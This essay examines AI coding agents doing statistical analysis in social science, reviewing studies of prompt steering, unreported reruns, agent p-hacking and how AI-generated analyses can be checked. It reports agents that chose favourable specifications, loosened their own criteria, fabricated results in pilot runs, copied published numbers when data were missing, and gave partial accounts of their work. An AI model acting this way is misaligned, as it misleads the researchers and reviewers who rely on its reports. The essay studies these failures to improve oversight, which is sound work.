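To measure the effect of assistance, organizers could recruit 400 social scientists and give them two datasets that nobody has published on. One would be real, and the other simulated, so that the organizers knew the true effect. They would randomly assign 100 people to each of four groups:

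- Researchers who work without AI.
- Researchers who all use the same assistant.
- Researchers who use assistants from several companies, assigned at random.
- Researchers who give the task to an agent and only review its report.

Software would log every specification that anyone ran, along with the prompts and the estimate each person chose to report.

If AI assistance narrows the range of choices analysts make across a field, estimates would vary less in the group sharing one assistant than in the group without AI. If it makes those choices depend on which company's assistant an analyst uses, estimates in the group with several assistants would cluster by company. If it lets each person try more analyses, the logs of assisted researchers would contain more specifications, and the organizers could check whether people reported a typical estimate from their own log or an extreme one.

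With 100 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a standard deviation about a quarter smaller than that of the group without AI, if the estimates roughly follow a bell curve. The human estimates in the finance study had far more extreme values than a bell curve would produce, so the organizers should also compare the spread of the middle half of each group's estimates, and they might need more people.

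The simulated data would show whether less variation is an improvement. If the assisted researchers' estimates clustered around the true effect, the assistant would have removed errors. If they clustered around a wrong value, any other team that used the same assistant would think the result was robust. The organizers could also test how well the prompts predict each person's estimate and whether the model's name predicts it better.

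## Steered prompts and unreported runs

A researcher who wants a particular result from an agent can ask for it, or can send a neutral request many times and publish the session that gave that result. With the home-working survey, the researcher could ask the agent once to "find the model that best shows the benefit of working from home", or ask it twenty times to "estimate how satisfaction varies with days at home" and keep one script. Anyone who reads the published prompt will notice the request for a benefit, but not the nineteen discarded sessions.

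### Asking for support

Bertran and colleagues measured how far a request can move a conclusion, using five versions of the same task.

| Version | Message to the agent |
|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false, and apparent support may be noise |
| Neutral | None |
| Enthusiastic | Assume the hypothesis is true; the result is for a leading journal |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely and present the most favourable defensible analysis |
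| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, with an order to maximize the support by any means |

All four models had a higher support rate with the strongly confirmation-seeking version than with the sceptical one. The gap was 34 percentage points for the question about TV news and 66 points for the trial of AI assistance for programmers. Stating a belief, as the sceptical and enthusiastic versions do, had much less effect.

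The confirmation-seeking prompt tells the agent to use one-sided tests, to try many transformations, subgroups and types of model, and to present its data handling as standard quality control. The resulting script contains only familiar techniques, so a referee who sees only the script would struggle to object to it. The strongest version of the prompt adds the sentence "Do not mention this anywhere in your report." The prompt may then be the only document in the replication package that shows the analysis was steered.

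An author could hide a steering instruction by publishing a neutral version of the prompt instead. Publishing the transcript makes this harder, though authors can edit transcripts too. Disclosure therefore works best for revealing steering that authors didn't notice, which happens when they write to an assistant as they would to a sympathetic colleague.

### Verdicts that part from the estimates

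Alizadeh and colleagues added one instruction to the immigration task, telling the agent to explore alternative defensible approaches and select the results that "most closely align" with the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 neutral runs and in 18 of 20 with the added instruction. For Codex, the count rose from 3 to 5.

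The estimates hardly changed. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, but both increases could be due to chance. Claude Code ran much the same regressions as before but described them differently.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to missing rules for what would count as support. In the neutral condition, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated such a rule in advance, for example that at least four of six coefficients had to be negative and significant, and 10 final reports quoted the rule. With the instruction, 8 plans stated a rule and only 2 final reports quoted it. Of the 12 runs with the instruction but no rule, at least 10 ended in support.

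That explanation is incomplete. At most 12 of the 18 runs that ended in support lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs that wrote one also ended in support. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule did. Three runs loosened their criteria, one of them by relying on a p-value of 0.10. A rule that the agent writes after reading the instruction seems to be weak protection.

It is better for the researcher to write the rule before the agent starts and have a script apply it. For the survey, the rule might be "supported if the coefficient on days at home is positive with p below 0.05, adjusting for age and income". Readers who have all the estimates can also apply their own rule and ignore the agent's prose.

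*Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) distinguishes a model's capacity to reach correct conclusions from its integrity, meaning that its conclusions don't change when someone adds irrelevant cues about the desired outcome. In this case, Claude Code's regressions would pass a test of capacity, but its verdicts would fail a test of integrity.

Estimates can also change if the request is blunt enough. Samuel Asher and colleagues at Stanford University ran 640 sessions for *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026). Miao and colleagues summarize this study and that of Bertran and colleagues as showing that explicit prompting can push agents to inflate their estimates, while ordinary or directional wording shifts them only modestly.

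### A request for something compelling

Few researchers would write any of those blunt prompts, but many would write the one that Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment-support programme, each with 2,000 participants, in which the programme had no effect on anything. They told the agent that its team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. They did not specify a direction for the finding, and they encouraged the agent to explain its choice and discuss the finding's exploratory nature.

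OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of the 99 trials in which its code worked. The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The simulated data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. If the 18 tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in 60% of trials (1 − 0.95¹⁸). An agent can also vary the subgroup and the adjustments, which gives it more chances to find a significant result.

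The agents' code worked correctly. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the programs that GPT-6-Luna had chosen on fresh simulated data, again with no effect, they got significant results 4.1 to 5.9% of the time, close to the 5% expected. A journal could test such a script on artificial data and find no fault, because the fault lies in how the agent chose it. Readers who saw the prompt would at least know to distrust the p-value, but not by how much.

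### Where the wording made little difference

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* reports contrary evidence. Holtdirk and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check published claims, once encouraging it to provide supportive evidence and once encouraging it to be critical. The share of studies in which the model came within 0.05 of the published effect differed by 4 percentage points between the two prompts, or about seven of 169 studies.

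The task left less room for steering. The model had the article and a specific claim to test. Under the neutral prompt it agreed with the original conclusion in 80% of studies, so the data usually supported the claim. An agent asked to find support for such a claim has little reason to search for a favorable analysis. Holtdirk and colleagues also averaged five runs per study, which reduces the effect of an occasional extreme run.

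The measure may also hide some movement in the estimates. Suppose the published effect is 0.30 in two studies, and the neutral estimates are 0.20 and 0.28. If a supportive framing raises both by 0.08, the first moves inside the 0.05 band and the second moves out of it. The rate stays at one in two, although both estimates have shifted in the direction the user wanted. Support rates for each framing would allow a fairer comparison with the other experiments. Still, the result makes sense as a lesson about task design, because an agent with a fixed target and an ordinary request has less room to favor the result the user wants.

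### A belief repeated ten times

It is less settled whether a stated belief alone steers an agent. Alizadeh and colleagues opened their prompt with the claim that the analyst "believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies". Both agents changed some of their methods. For instance, Claude Code added countries, and Codex added controls for stable differences between countries. The average estimates did not change, and supportive verdicts rose only from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex.

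Miao and colleagues got a much stronger effect. They chose four disputed questions about immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question they wrote two opposed personas, each a short paragraph, and gave each persona to 20 agents, 160 in all. Every agent had to analyze the data rigorously. It fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the hundred as its finding.

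On immigration, the gap between the two camps' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposed views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relationship with welfare attitudes.

In the session logs, the two camps got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap widened as the agents saw their estimates and decided what to try next, and widened again when they picked a finding. In one pair of sessions, both agents saw small negative estimates from simple regressions and responded in different but defensible ways. The agent with anti-immigration views treated the estimates as evidence, while the agent with pro-immigration views attributed them to differences between countries and changed the model.

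The design encouraged this. Each of the ten rounds began by telling the agents to "recall your perspective on this research question", and the hundred specifications they had to produce gave them many to choose from. Neither Bertran and colleagues nor Alizadeh and colleagues imposed either condition, which probably explains part of the difference.

Some of the effect may depend on the model. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the original prompts and a corrected version of the data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the original study, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive ones, much as before. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its persona. But GPT-6-Luna also produced 97 spurious findings when asked for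 something compelling. Newer models may therefore be less affected by an assigned opinion but still produce spurious findings when the prompt plainly demands results.

Reviewers had trouble spotting any of this. Miao and colleagues had another company's model review a summary of each of the 160 chosen analyses, and it judged 137 (86%) free of major errors. People with doctoral-level training in statistics also reviewed 40 of the analyses, and 31 (78%) passed with at least two of three reviewers. The 78% is uncertain because the human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). No reviewer saw the other 99 specifications. They judged only whether a competent researcher could defend the chosen analysis, and most of the analyses were defensible.

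### Ten runs of an innocent prompt

Now suppose the prompt is neutral and the author publishes it word for word. Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 2 of 20 neutral runs, a support rate of 10%. If runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs supports it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 65% for ten runs and 88% for twenty. It passes 95% at 29 runs. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, a session took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so twenty would cost about $34.

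Independence is a fair assumption if every session starts fresh with the same files and the same model, but not if the product remembers earlier sessions or the researcher edits the prompt between attempts. Editing usually raises the chance of a supportive run, because people edit toward the result they want. The 10% rate is also uncertain. With 2 successes in 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 32%, which puts the chance of at least one supportive run in ten attempts between about 11% and 98%.

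Unreported runs also make a published result weaker evidence. Suppose an agent supports a true hypothesis in 80% of runs and a false one in 10%. If the author runs the prompt once, a supportive result is eight times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. If the author runs it ten times and would publish any supportive run, a true hypothesis almost always yields at least one, and a false hypothesis does so 65% of the time. The published result is then only about 1.5 times as likely under a true hypothesis. After twenty runs the ratio is 1.1, so the result is almost no evidence for the hypothesis.

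The prompt, script and full transcript of the published session are the same in all three cases, so a reader can't tell from them how many other sessions there were. Running the prompt again can help a little. If a reader runs it thirty times and gets the published verdict three times, the author reported an unusual answer, but an honest author who ran it once would also get that answer about one time in ten.

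The direct remedy is to register the number of runs along with the prompt, the model snapshot and the rule for combining the results, and then to report every run. Trying a prompt privately beforehand doesn't change how often it supports the hypothesis. If that rate is 10% and the registered plan is ten runs, about one will support the hypothesis, and the researcher will have to report that. As with labelling, a researcher can still try many prompts and register the one that gives the most favourable results, so the wording needs to be public too.

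Registration works better when it also limits what the agents can see, because an agent that hasn't seen an estimate can't choose an analysis for the estimate it gives. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes such a procedure for 324 papers. The agents that rebuild a paper's data may not regress any outcome on the treatment. Another agent fixes the list of alternative specifications and the method for computing significance before any agent estimates those specifications. A script checks the files after each step, and the prompts and scripts are public.

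Logs are needed too. Miao and colleagues could trace the widening gap only because their software kept all hundred specifications from each session. An author can delete logs kept on their own computer. A registry or journal that ran the agents on its own server would have a count of sessions that the author couldn't alter, although the author could still run more sessions elsewhere beforehand.

### Testing the m-value

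When nobody kept a log, Miao and colleagues use the m-value to show where a published result falls in a pool of analyses by agents. For immigration and welfare, the pool held 4,392 specifications that had passed review. They compared 897 analyses by 42 human teams with this pool, and 13.5% of the human analyses fell in its most extreme 5%.

They interpret the excess as a sign of selective reporting. Their best evidence is that 40% of the significant human analyses had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses. Rebuilding the pool with Codex and GPT-5.4 gave the same classification for 93% of the human results.

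But the pool may have left out approaches that people use. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never used. The agents also worked from a list of seven kinds of choice, such as the outcome, the sample and the controls. Balaji and colleagues contrast this with the looser instructions of Bertran and colleagues, whose agents made many choices missing from a list drawn up in advance.

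The 897 analyses also aren't separate decisions, since teams reported an average of 21 each. A team that openly reports 21 results, including awkward ones, is unlikely to be hiding others. Because results from one team resemble each other, a few unusual teams could produce much of the excess. The main test of whether the m-values are evenly spread treats all the analyses as independent, so it overstates the certainty of its result.

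The mix of personas also affects m. Suppose a pool of 100 analyses of the survey includes two with estimates as high as the published one, so that m = 2 × 2/100 = 0.04. Someone then adds 50 analyses by agents with a passion for home working, and ten of those reach the published estimate. Now 12 of 150 do, and m = 2 × 12/150 = 0.16, although the data and the article haven't changed. Gunsilius and colleagues raise this objection. If personas no longer spread out the newest models' estimates, a pool from those models could be narrower, and the same human results might look more extreme next year than they do now.

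### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues take a different route, which doesn't need a pool. They ask how much more often an agent chooses an analysis when that analysis looks good. An agent is a program, so they can reset it and run it again, with the same prompt, on random portions of the data. The corrected p-value is

corrected p = p × λ

where λ is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at most p, divided by the probability that it chooses the analysis at all. If the agent ignores the results, λ is 1 and nothing changes.

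In the immigration example, GPT-6-Luna was working for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank that wanted to "lead with the most compelling finding". It ran the same regression on six welfare questions and chose the one on unemployment, with p = 0.0123, because it had "the clearest negative estimate". In its log, it nevertheless called the other five regressions a "breadth check". This is a good argument for publishing transcripts, since only someone who read the log would know about all six regressions or could compare the agent's account with what it did.

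Gunsilius and colleagues then drew sets of 16 of the 46 countries. They replayed the agent on 500 sets where the unemployment regression gave a p-value of 0.0123 or less and on 500 where it didn't. The agent chose that regression 79 times in the first group and 32 times in the second. After weighting for how rarely such small p-values occur by chance, λ is 2.42, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.030. The finding is still significant at the 5% level, but by a smaller margin. The m-value for the same result, from a pool of 811 analyses, was 0.23, which is unremarkable. The two methods don't contradict each other, because a result can be typical of what agents try and still have been reported because of its p-value.

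In simulated trials where the programme had no effect, the correction cut the rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. It also made real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect in 78.8% of trials and the corrected test in 49.5%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99.0% and 87.9%.

The method also has conditions that are hard to meet. The agent must describe its own analysis accurately. It must choose the same analysis often enough for the repeats to be counted, but in 19 of the 99 simulated trials it never chose the original again in 640 replays. It must also select analyses in much the same way on a small portion of the data as on the whole. The theory calls for that portion to be a tiny fraction of the data, but 16 of 46 countries is about a third.

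The most important assumption Gunsilius and colleagues make about prompts is that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data and didn't revise it afterwards. Their correction therefore accounts for the agent's selection but not the researcher's. If someone ran the agent ten times and kept the smallest p-value, the correction would be too small. In principle an outsider could replay that procedure too, with ten times the computation, but only if the author disclosed it.

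Still, a sceptic with the exact prompt, the data and the model can measure how strongly the agent favoured significant results, whereas the code alone only lets the sceptic confirm the reported number.

### Auditing prompts that authors have already published

Nobody knows how often authors run a prompt several times and publish one session, but researchers could find out from existing articles. They could collect 200 papers in which an agent did the whole analysis without corrections along the way, the authors published the prompt and data, and the model snapshot is still available. They would run each prompt 30 times and rank the published estimate among the 31 results. If authors had published the only session they ran, every rank would be equally likely. If the published estimates clustered at the end that favours the authors' hypotheses, that would be evidence of selection. At $1.68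 a session, the study would cost about $10,000. It would need to be done soon, because model snapshots become unavailable.

An audit of this kind would measure selection but not whether disclosure reduces it. To test that, a registry could recruit 300 research teams and give them a real dataset in which it had secretly shuffled the variable of interest, so that any effect they found would be false. One group would submit code, another would also submit its final prompt, and a third would have to run all its agents on the registry's server, which would publish every session. If the teams that submitted a prompt reported as many false effects as those that submitted only code, requiring prompts would do little to deter selection. If only the server reduced the number of false effects, journals would have to decide whether to run one.

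A smaller experiment could help resolve the disagreement about beliefs. Researchers could state a belief once or before every round, require one specification or a hundred, and use models from 2025 and late 2026, with at least fifty runs for each combination. If the belief mattered only when it was repeated and the agents had a hundred results to choose from, authors could stop worrying about an opinion stated once in a prompt, and reviewers could concentrate on how many analyses the agent ran.

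## How far an AI-generated analysis can be checked

Gunsilius and colleagues could replay an agent because they had its exact prompt, the data and a model that was still available. People checking an agent's analysis often have only some of these, which limits what they can find out.

| Check | What it needs | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code again | Code, data and the right software | The code gives the reported numbers |
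| Compare the report with the session | The transcript | The agent did the work that the report describes |
| Judge the method | A full account of the analysis, and someone who knows the subject | The analysis is a sensible answer to the question |
| Try other analyses | The data and many more runs | The conclusion doesn't depend on one specification |

An analysis can pass one check and fail another. A script that runs without errors may apply the wrong method, and a report can accurately describe a faulty analysis.

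### Running the code again

Re-execution is the easiest check to automate, because an agent can install missing software, repair file paths and run a script on its own. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, which tests this with 221 tasks from 54 papers. In a typical task, the agent must report one coefficient to three decimal places or identify the measure with the highest value in a figure. The researchers first ran each paper's code three times and kept only the results that matched the article every time, so a wrong answer is the agent's mistake. They also removed titles and authors' names from the files and switched off web search.

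Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks, often because it couldn't deal with a missing R package or a file path from the author's computer. It scored 62.1% with extra advice on fixing such problems, which the researchers added because it scored only 47.2% with the prompt that Claude Code received.

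A journal would care more about the share of papers for which an agent answered every question correctly, which was 78.0% for Claude Code and 35.8% for Codex. An editor who relied on Claude Code would have had doubts about roughly 12 of the 54 papers because of the agent's mistakes.

Ten of the tasks had no correct numerical answer because the authors hadn't shared the necessary data. For example, one study of people who cheat on surveys came with its German sample but not its US sample, so the right answer to a question about US respondents was "No Data". Each agent attempted these ten tasks three times under each of three conditions.

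| What the agent received | Correct answers, Claude Code | Correct answers, Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Code, data and the published article | 19 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| The same, with an instruction to match the article | 21 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

Agents that had the article tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it. The instruction in the last row told them to explore alternative defensible approaches and select the results closest to the article's. The researchers say this instruction lowered Claude Code's result from 100% to 70%, but the 100% comes from runs without the article. With the article alone, Claude Code got 63%. The instruction therefore seems to have made Codex do worse, while the article alone seems to account for Claude Code's drop. With only ten tasks, none of these differences is very certain.

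The same instruction raised Codex's score on the full set of tasks to 74.1%, mainly because Codex stopped giving up. An agent pushed to match a result tries harder to repair broken code, but is also less likely to report that the data are missing.

A journal could avoid most of this by withholding the article until the agent has produced its numbers, then using a script to compare them with those in the article. It should probably hide the authors' names as well. On 28 social science packages from CORE-Bench, an older test, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. After the researchers removed these, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

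SocSci-Repro-Bench leaves out the case a journal would most like to catch, in which the code runs but gives a different number from the article. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro looked for such cases in 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals. Their automated workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or appendices, or 78%, according to their abstract, as quoted in Cowen's *Merging LLMs and economics research* (2026). Many of these may be trivial, but someone has to check them, which at half an hour each would take about 1,730 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work.

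### Comparing the report with the session

A report can also include claims that no script would confirm or refute, such as "we tried several other models and the result held". Only the transcript shows whether the agent tried them.

Bertran and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit the transcripts of their runs and told it to act as "reviewer #2", academic slang for a harsh referee. It scored each analysis on criteria such as whether the analysis estimated the right quantity and whether the conclusion followed from the estimate. If it couldn't find the results the report claimed, it had to give zero on every criterion. About a third of the runs failed, and the failure rate depended heavily on the prompt.

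| Prompt | All four models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder 480B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 21% failed | 8% | 31% |
| Neutral | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| Enthusiastic | 22% | 3% | 31% |
| Confirmation-seeking | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | 57% | 48% | 84% |

Excluding the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap in support rates between the sceptical and confirmation-seeking prompts but didn't close it. Nearly half of the runs with the most extreme prompt passed. The auditor's written reasons mention specification search and overclaiming much more often for the confirmation-seeking runs. But a transcript normally includes the prompt, so the auditor may also have been reacting to the prompt.

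The neutral prompt told the agents not to fabricate data or results, as some had done in pilot runs. A reader needs the transcript as well as the prompt to find out whether an agent obeyed.

The auditor didn't consistently catch some simpler mistakes. In just under 1% of runs, the agent got the direction wrong, for instance by reporting support for a hypothesis when the estimate pointed the other way. Bertran and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that compares the sign of each estimate with the predicted direction and corrects the verdict. For checks this simple, a few lines of code are more reliable than a language model.

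Bertran and colleagues don't report how often people would have agreed with the auditor, and they call evaluating such auditors an open question. The one-third failure rate therefore includes both bad analyses and the auditor's mistakes, in unknown proportions.

### Rebuilding the analysis from a description

Zeng and colleagues have an inspector model rebuild the analysis from its written workflow, so they don't have to read the transcript. They tried this on 1,032 data analysis questions with five models from 2024 and early 2025. A person who checked 150 of the inspector's decisions agreed with 98.7% of them.

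The hardest questions were 239 tasks taken from real scientific projects. The table shows the results with a simple instruction to think step by step. Zeng and colleagues also had two experienced human analysts solve the same tasks, which took about an hour each.

| Analyst | Workflows the inspector could rebuild | Correct answers among these | Correct answers among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
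| Llama 3.3 | 24% | 61% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 57% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 43% | 42% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 39% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Human analysts | 67% | 71% | 58% |

The last column leaves out programs that didn't run. For most models, a workflow that the inspector could rebuild was more likely to be right. For o3-mini, whose workflows were the easiest to rebuild, those the inspector could rebuild were about as likely to be right as the others. The inspector rebuilt 132 of its 239 analyses, and 83 of those had the wrong answer.

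Zeng and colleagues then told the analyst when the inspector had failed to rebuild an analysis, and had it try again. After this feedback, the inspector could rebuild 171 of o3-mini's analyses, up from 132, while the number of correct answers fell from 76 to 74. The model's descriptions of its work had become more complete, but its answers were no more accurate. Across all the models and questions, accuracy on the repeated tasks rose by about 4 percentage points, so the feedback helped a little on average.

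An answer counts as wrong here if it differs from the benchmark's single answer. Some of these questions have more than one defensible answer, which may be why the experts matched the benchmark only two thirds of the time. A failed rebuild is also weak evidence of a mistake. On an easier set of questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 78% correctly, but the inspector could rebuild only 48% of its workflows.

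Newer models would surely score higher, but a better inspector would still test only whether the description is complete. In the home-working survey, a workflow with the step "drop the 120 people with no income figure" would pass whether or not dropping them was a good idea.

### When the plan is right and the code is wrong

Zeng and colleagues want a person to judge the workflow instead of the code. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, found that a good plan is a poor basis for judging what an agent's code does. They used published data on 7,802 eyes of patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London who had received injections for a disease that damages central vision. They took their reference results from the original study's R script.

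Researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a chat assistant, as a coding agent and in a more autonomous mode called Cowork. One prompt supplied only the data and requested research questions. Another described the outcomes to study and left the agent to write and carry out a plan. The third included a detailed plan. The researchers repeated each combination of mode and prompt three times, for a total of 27 runs, and assessed the runs at five stages.

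| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposing questions | 18 questions, rated 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty |
| Writing a plan | All nine plans chose suitable statistical methods |
| Writing and running the code | The same errors recurred from run to run |
| Reporting the numbers | The text matched the logs in nearly all runs |
| Writing a narrative summary | 8 of 17 fully satisfactory, 7 with a minor issue, 2 with notable errors |

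When the agent wrote its own plan, all six runs in the chat and coding modes analyzed 5,794 eyes for the first outcome, while the reference analysis included 5,978. The cause was a boundary error, similar to reading "two days or more" as "more than two days". Omitting the 184 eyes hardly changed the main results, but nothing in the output would have alerted a reader to the omission.

A more damaging error involved the number of injections. The detailed plan excluded this variable from the regression and gave the reason, but several runs included it anyway. One of the main results was a hazard ratio comparing how quickly eyes reached good vision depending on their starting vision. The reference value was 1.43, but four of the eight completed runs with the detailed plan gave values between 1.22 and 1.26. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the bias to the injection variable. Two of the best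 plans the agent wrote itself also led to some of the worst code. The researchers conclude that reviewers should compare the regression formula with the plan line by line.

An inspector like the one Zeng and colleagues propose could miss this mistake. The inspector is meant to catch it by writing new code from the plan, which should leave the injections out. But several runs that wrote code from the detailed plan made the same mistake, so an inspector could make it too and then report a match.

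The two worst summaries show that a report can match the analysis and still be wrong. In one, a coding error had reversed the direction of a result. The agent copied the number accurately and wrote that better initial vision was "paradoxically" associated with a shorter period of good vision. Someone comparing the report with the transcript would have found no discrepancy, but an eye specialist would probably have questioned the word "paradoxically". The other summary claimed that one drug restored vision better than another, which the original study had not found.

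Wu and colleagues found faults in the reference analysis itself. Several of its variables broke an assumption of the statistical model, and its code did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient. None of the agents checked the statistical model's assumptions in the original runs, but they did so in nearly every run when Wu and colleagues later asked them to. A checker that judged the agents only by whether they matched the published numbers would have rewarded them for repeating these faults.

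### Agreement between runs

Trying other analyses is the most demanding check, and a careful review of one analysis can't replace it. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, reviewers passed most of the analyses on both sides of each disputed question.

Running the same agent again is a poor way to check an analysis, because the agent can make the same choice each time, as Codex did in its runs on trading volume. In the eye study, all three of the coding agent's runs excluded the same 184 eyes, and two of its scripts behaved identically throughout.

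### What a transcript shows and what it leaves out

A transcript records what happened after the prompt, so it can reveal work that the final report leaves out. In the eye study, one script crashed, the agent fixed it and ran it again, and its summary described only the second run. That omission is harmless if the agent only corrected a typo. But if it changed the regression until something worked, a reader would want to know, and the prompt wouldn't show it.

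*AI-Generated Economics Papers* shows how much an author can publish without a transcript. The economist Jason Furman built a system in which Claude writes a whole paper from a short request, often a single line. He has published five of the papers with their scripts, a list of data sources and, where there was one, the exact request, but he warns readers that the papers are "not verified". The request is the only human input to each paper, but the system is private apart from a description, so readers can't see the standing instructions that guided Claude from the request to the finished analysis.

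Access to an agent's working files may change how reviewers judge its work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 computer science papers. A model that read only the manuscripts rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Other agents then inspected the files behind each paper, and people made a final assessment. None of the 117 reached the standard for acceptance. Because the second review added people as well as files, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the files.

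Published transcripts omit sessions that the author chose not to publish, and they may omit the provider's system prompt. They also don't show what the researcher already knew. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) asked several models to check four published papers, each with an error that he had helped to identify or correct. He published the transcripts but warned that someone skimming them might think the strongest model would have found the errors on its own. He knew where to direct its attention, and the transcripts don't show how he came to ask his questions.

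Privacy is another problem. An agent that opens the home-working survey will probably print some rows to see what they look like, and the transcript will then contain people's incomes and their comments about their managers. The researcher has to delete those lines before publishing, and outsiders then can't tell whether they contained anything else.

The length of a run also limits checking. Bertran and colleagues allowed up to 250 messages per run. Few referees will read that much, so in practice another model will, and readers will have to trust that model.

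### Who checks the checker

The easiest way to check an AI-generated analysis is with a model from the same company as the one that produced it, but that check is probably the least independent. Researchers can use a different company's model instead. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) had Claude carry out a study of 11,718 economics working papers and ChatGPT replicate it independently. Matching results from two companies' models are better evidence than matching results from a second run of Claude, but both models could still make the same mistake.

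Suppose an analyst model and a checker model each miss the same kind of error in 20% of analyses. If their misses are independent, both will miss it in 4% of analyses (0.2 × 0.2), but if they always miss it in the same analyses, the figure stays at 20% and the checker catches none of the errors the analyst misses. Zeng and colleagues warn that their analyst and inspector can be wrong in the same way, and Bertran and colleagues mention blind spots that models inherit from similar training data. Neither group measured the overlap. Models may also agree too readily with what they check. One hint is that the model in the study by Holtdirk and colleagues reached the original authors' conclusion more often than human reanalysts did.

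At the University of Zurich, Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* uses Claude Code to write economics papers from public data, including choosing the question and writing the R scripts. Eleven models from seven companies rank the ideas, review the drafts and audit the code, and no model evaluates its own work. According to *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), the project had produced 912 papers, and a Google model that compared them in pairs with published articles chose the human paper 82.9% of the time. *HLER* (2026) criticizes the project's reliance on full automation, citing invented hypotheses and too few checks on whether a study is feasible.

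The reviews by several companies' models did not prevent serious mistakes. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an article in The Economist about a check of 1,000 of the papers. David Yanagizawa-Drott, who works on the project, and his colleague Olaf Willner ran the check with another AI verifier. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. Some of these errors invalidated the main result. The Economist also had the company Refine check 100 articles that leading economics journals had accepted in 2026. Refine's models raised 4,158 issues, about 42 per article, and one article in ten had a grave error.

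The article cautions against comparing the 84% for automated papers with the 10% for human papers. A person checked the human papers for serious errors, while an AI verifier, according to The Economist, checked the automated ones. The 84% is too high if the verifier raises false alarms, and could be too low if the verifier tends to miss the same errors as the models that wrote the papers. Even if the true figure were much lower, the automated papers would still need checking before anyone relied on them.

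People can check the analysis as a last resort, but they have little time. Wu and colleagues describe a "verification time-tax", meaning that reviewing an agent's code line by line uses up much of the time the agent saved. At one working day per paper, one expert would need more than four years to check the 1,000 papers in Zurich.

Confidentiality further limits who can check an analysis, because only people with permission to use the data can run the code on it. The conditions of access may also forbid sending the files to a commercial model, which would rule out automated checking.

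Checkers also can't rely on authors to tell them which papers need this attention. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) estimates in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* that between a quarter and a half of economics working papers showed signs of AI writing in the summer of 2026. In Wallsten's sample, about one paper in twenty disclosed AI use. The samples differ, and some authors may have used AI only for the writing and not for the analysis, but the gap suggests that many don't disclose their use.

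### Measuring what checkers miss

To find out how far automated checks can replace people, researchers need analyses whose faults they already know. They could collect 200 agent analyses from several companies' models and pay statisticians and subject experts to find and repair every fault. They would then plant one fault in half of the repaired versions, using mistakes that agents make, such as a wrong boundary, a variable that the plan rules out, a reported number that the code doesn't produce or a robustness check that was never run. They would also keep the unrepaired originals, because natural faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

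Four kinds of checker would examine each analysis: the model that wrote it, another model from the same company, a model from a different company, and a statistician given three hours. Every checker would receive the report, code and data, and half of them, chosen at random, would also receive the transcript. The researchers would record the faults found, the false alarms and the cost.

The most useful number would be the share of faults that both the writer's model and the other company's model missed. If that share were close to what we would expect from models that miss faults independently, journals could combine several models and use human reviewers only where the models disagree. If the two models missed the same faults, adding more models would give editors false confidence, and a person would have to read at least the regression formula and the rules for who is in the sample. Comparing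 checkers with and without transcripts would show whether journals should ask for transcripts, or whether code and data reveal nearly as much with far less to read.
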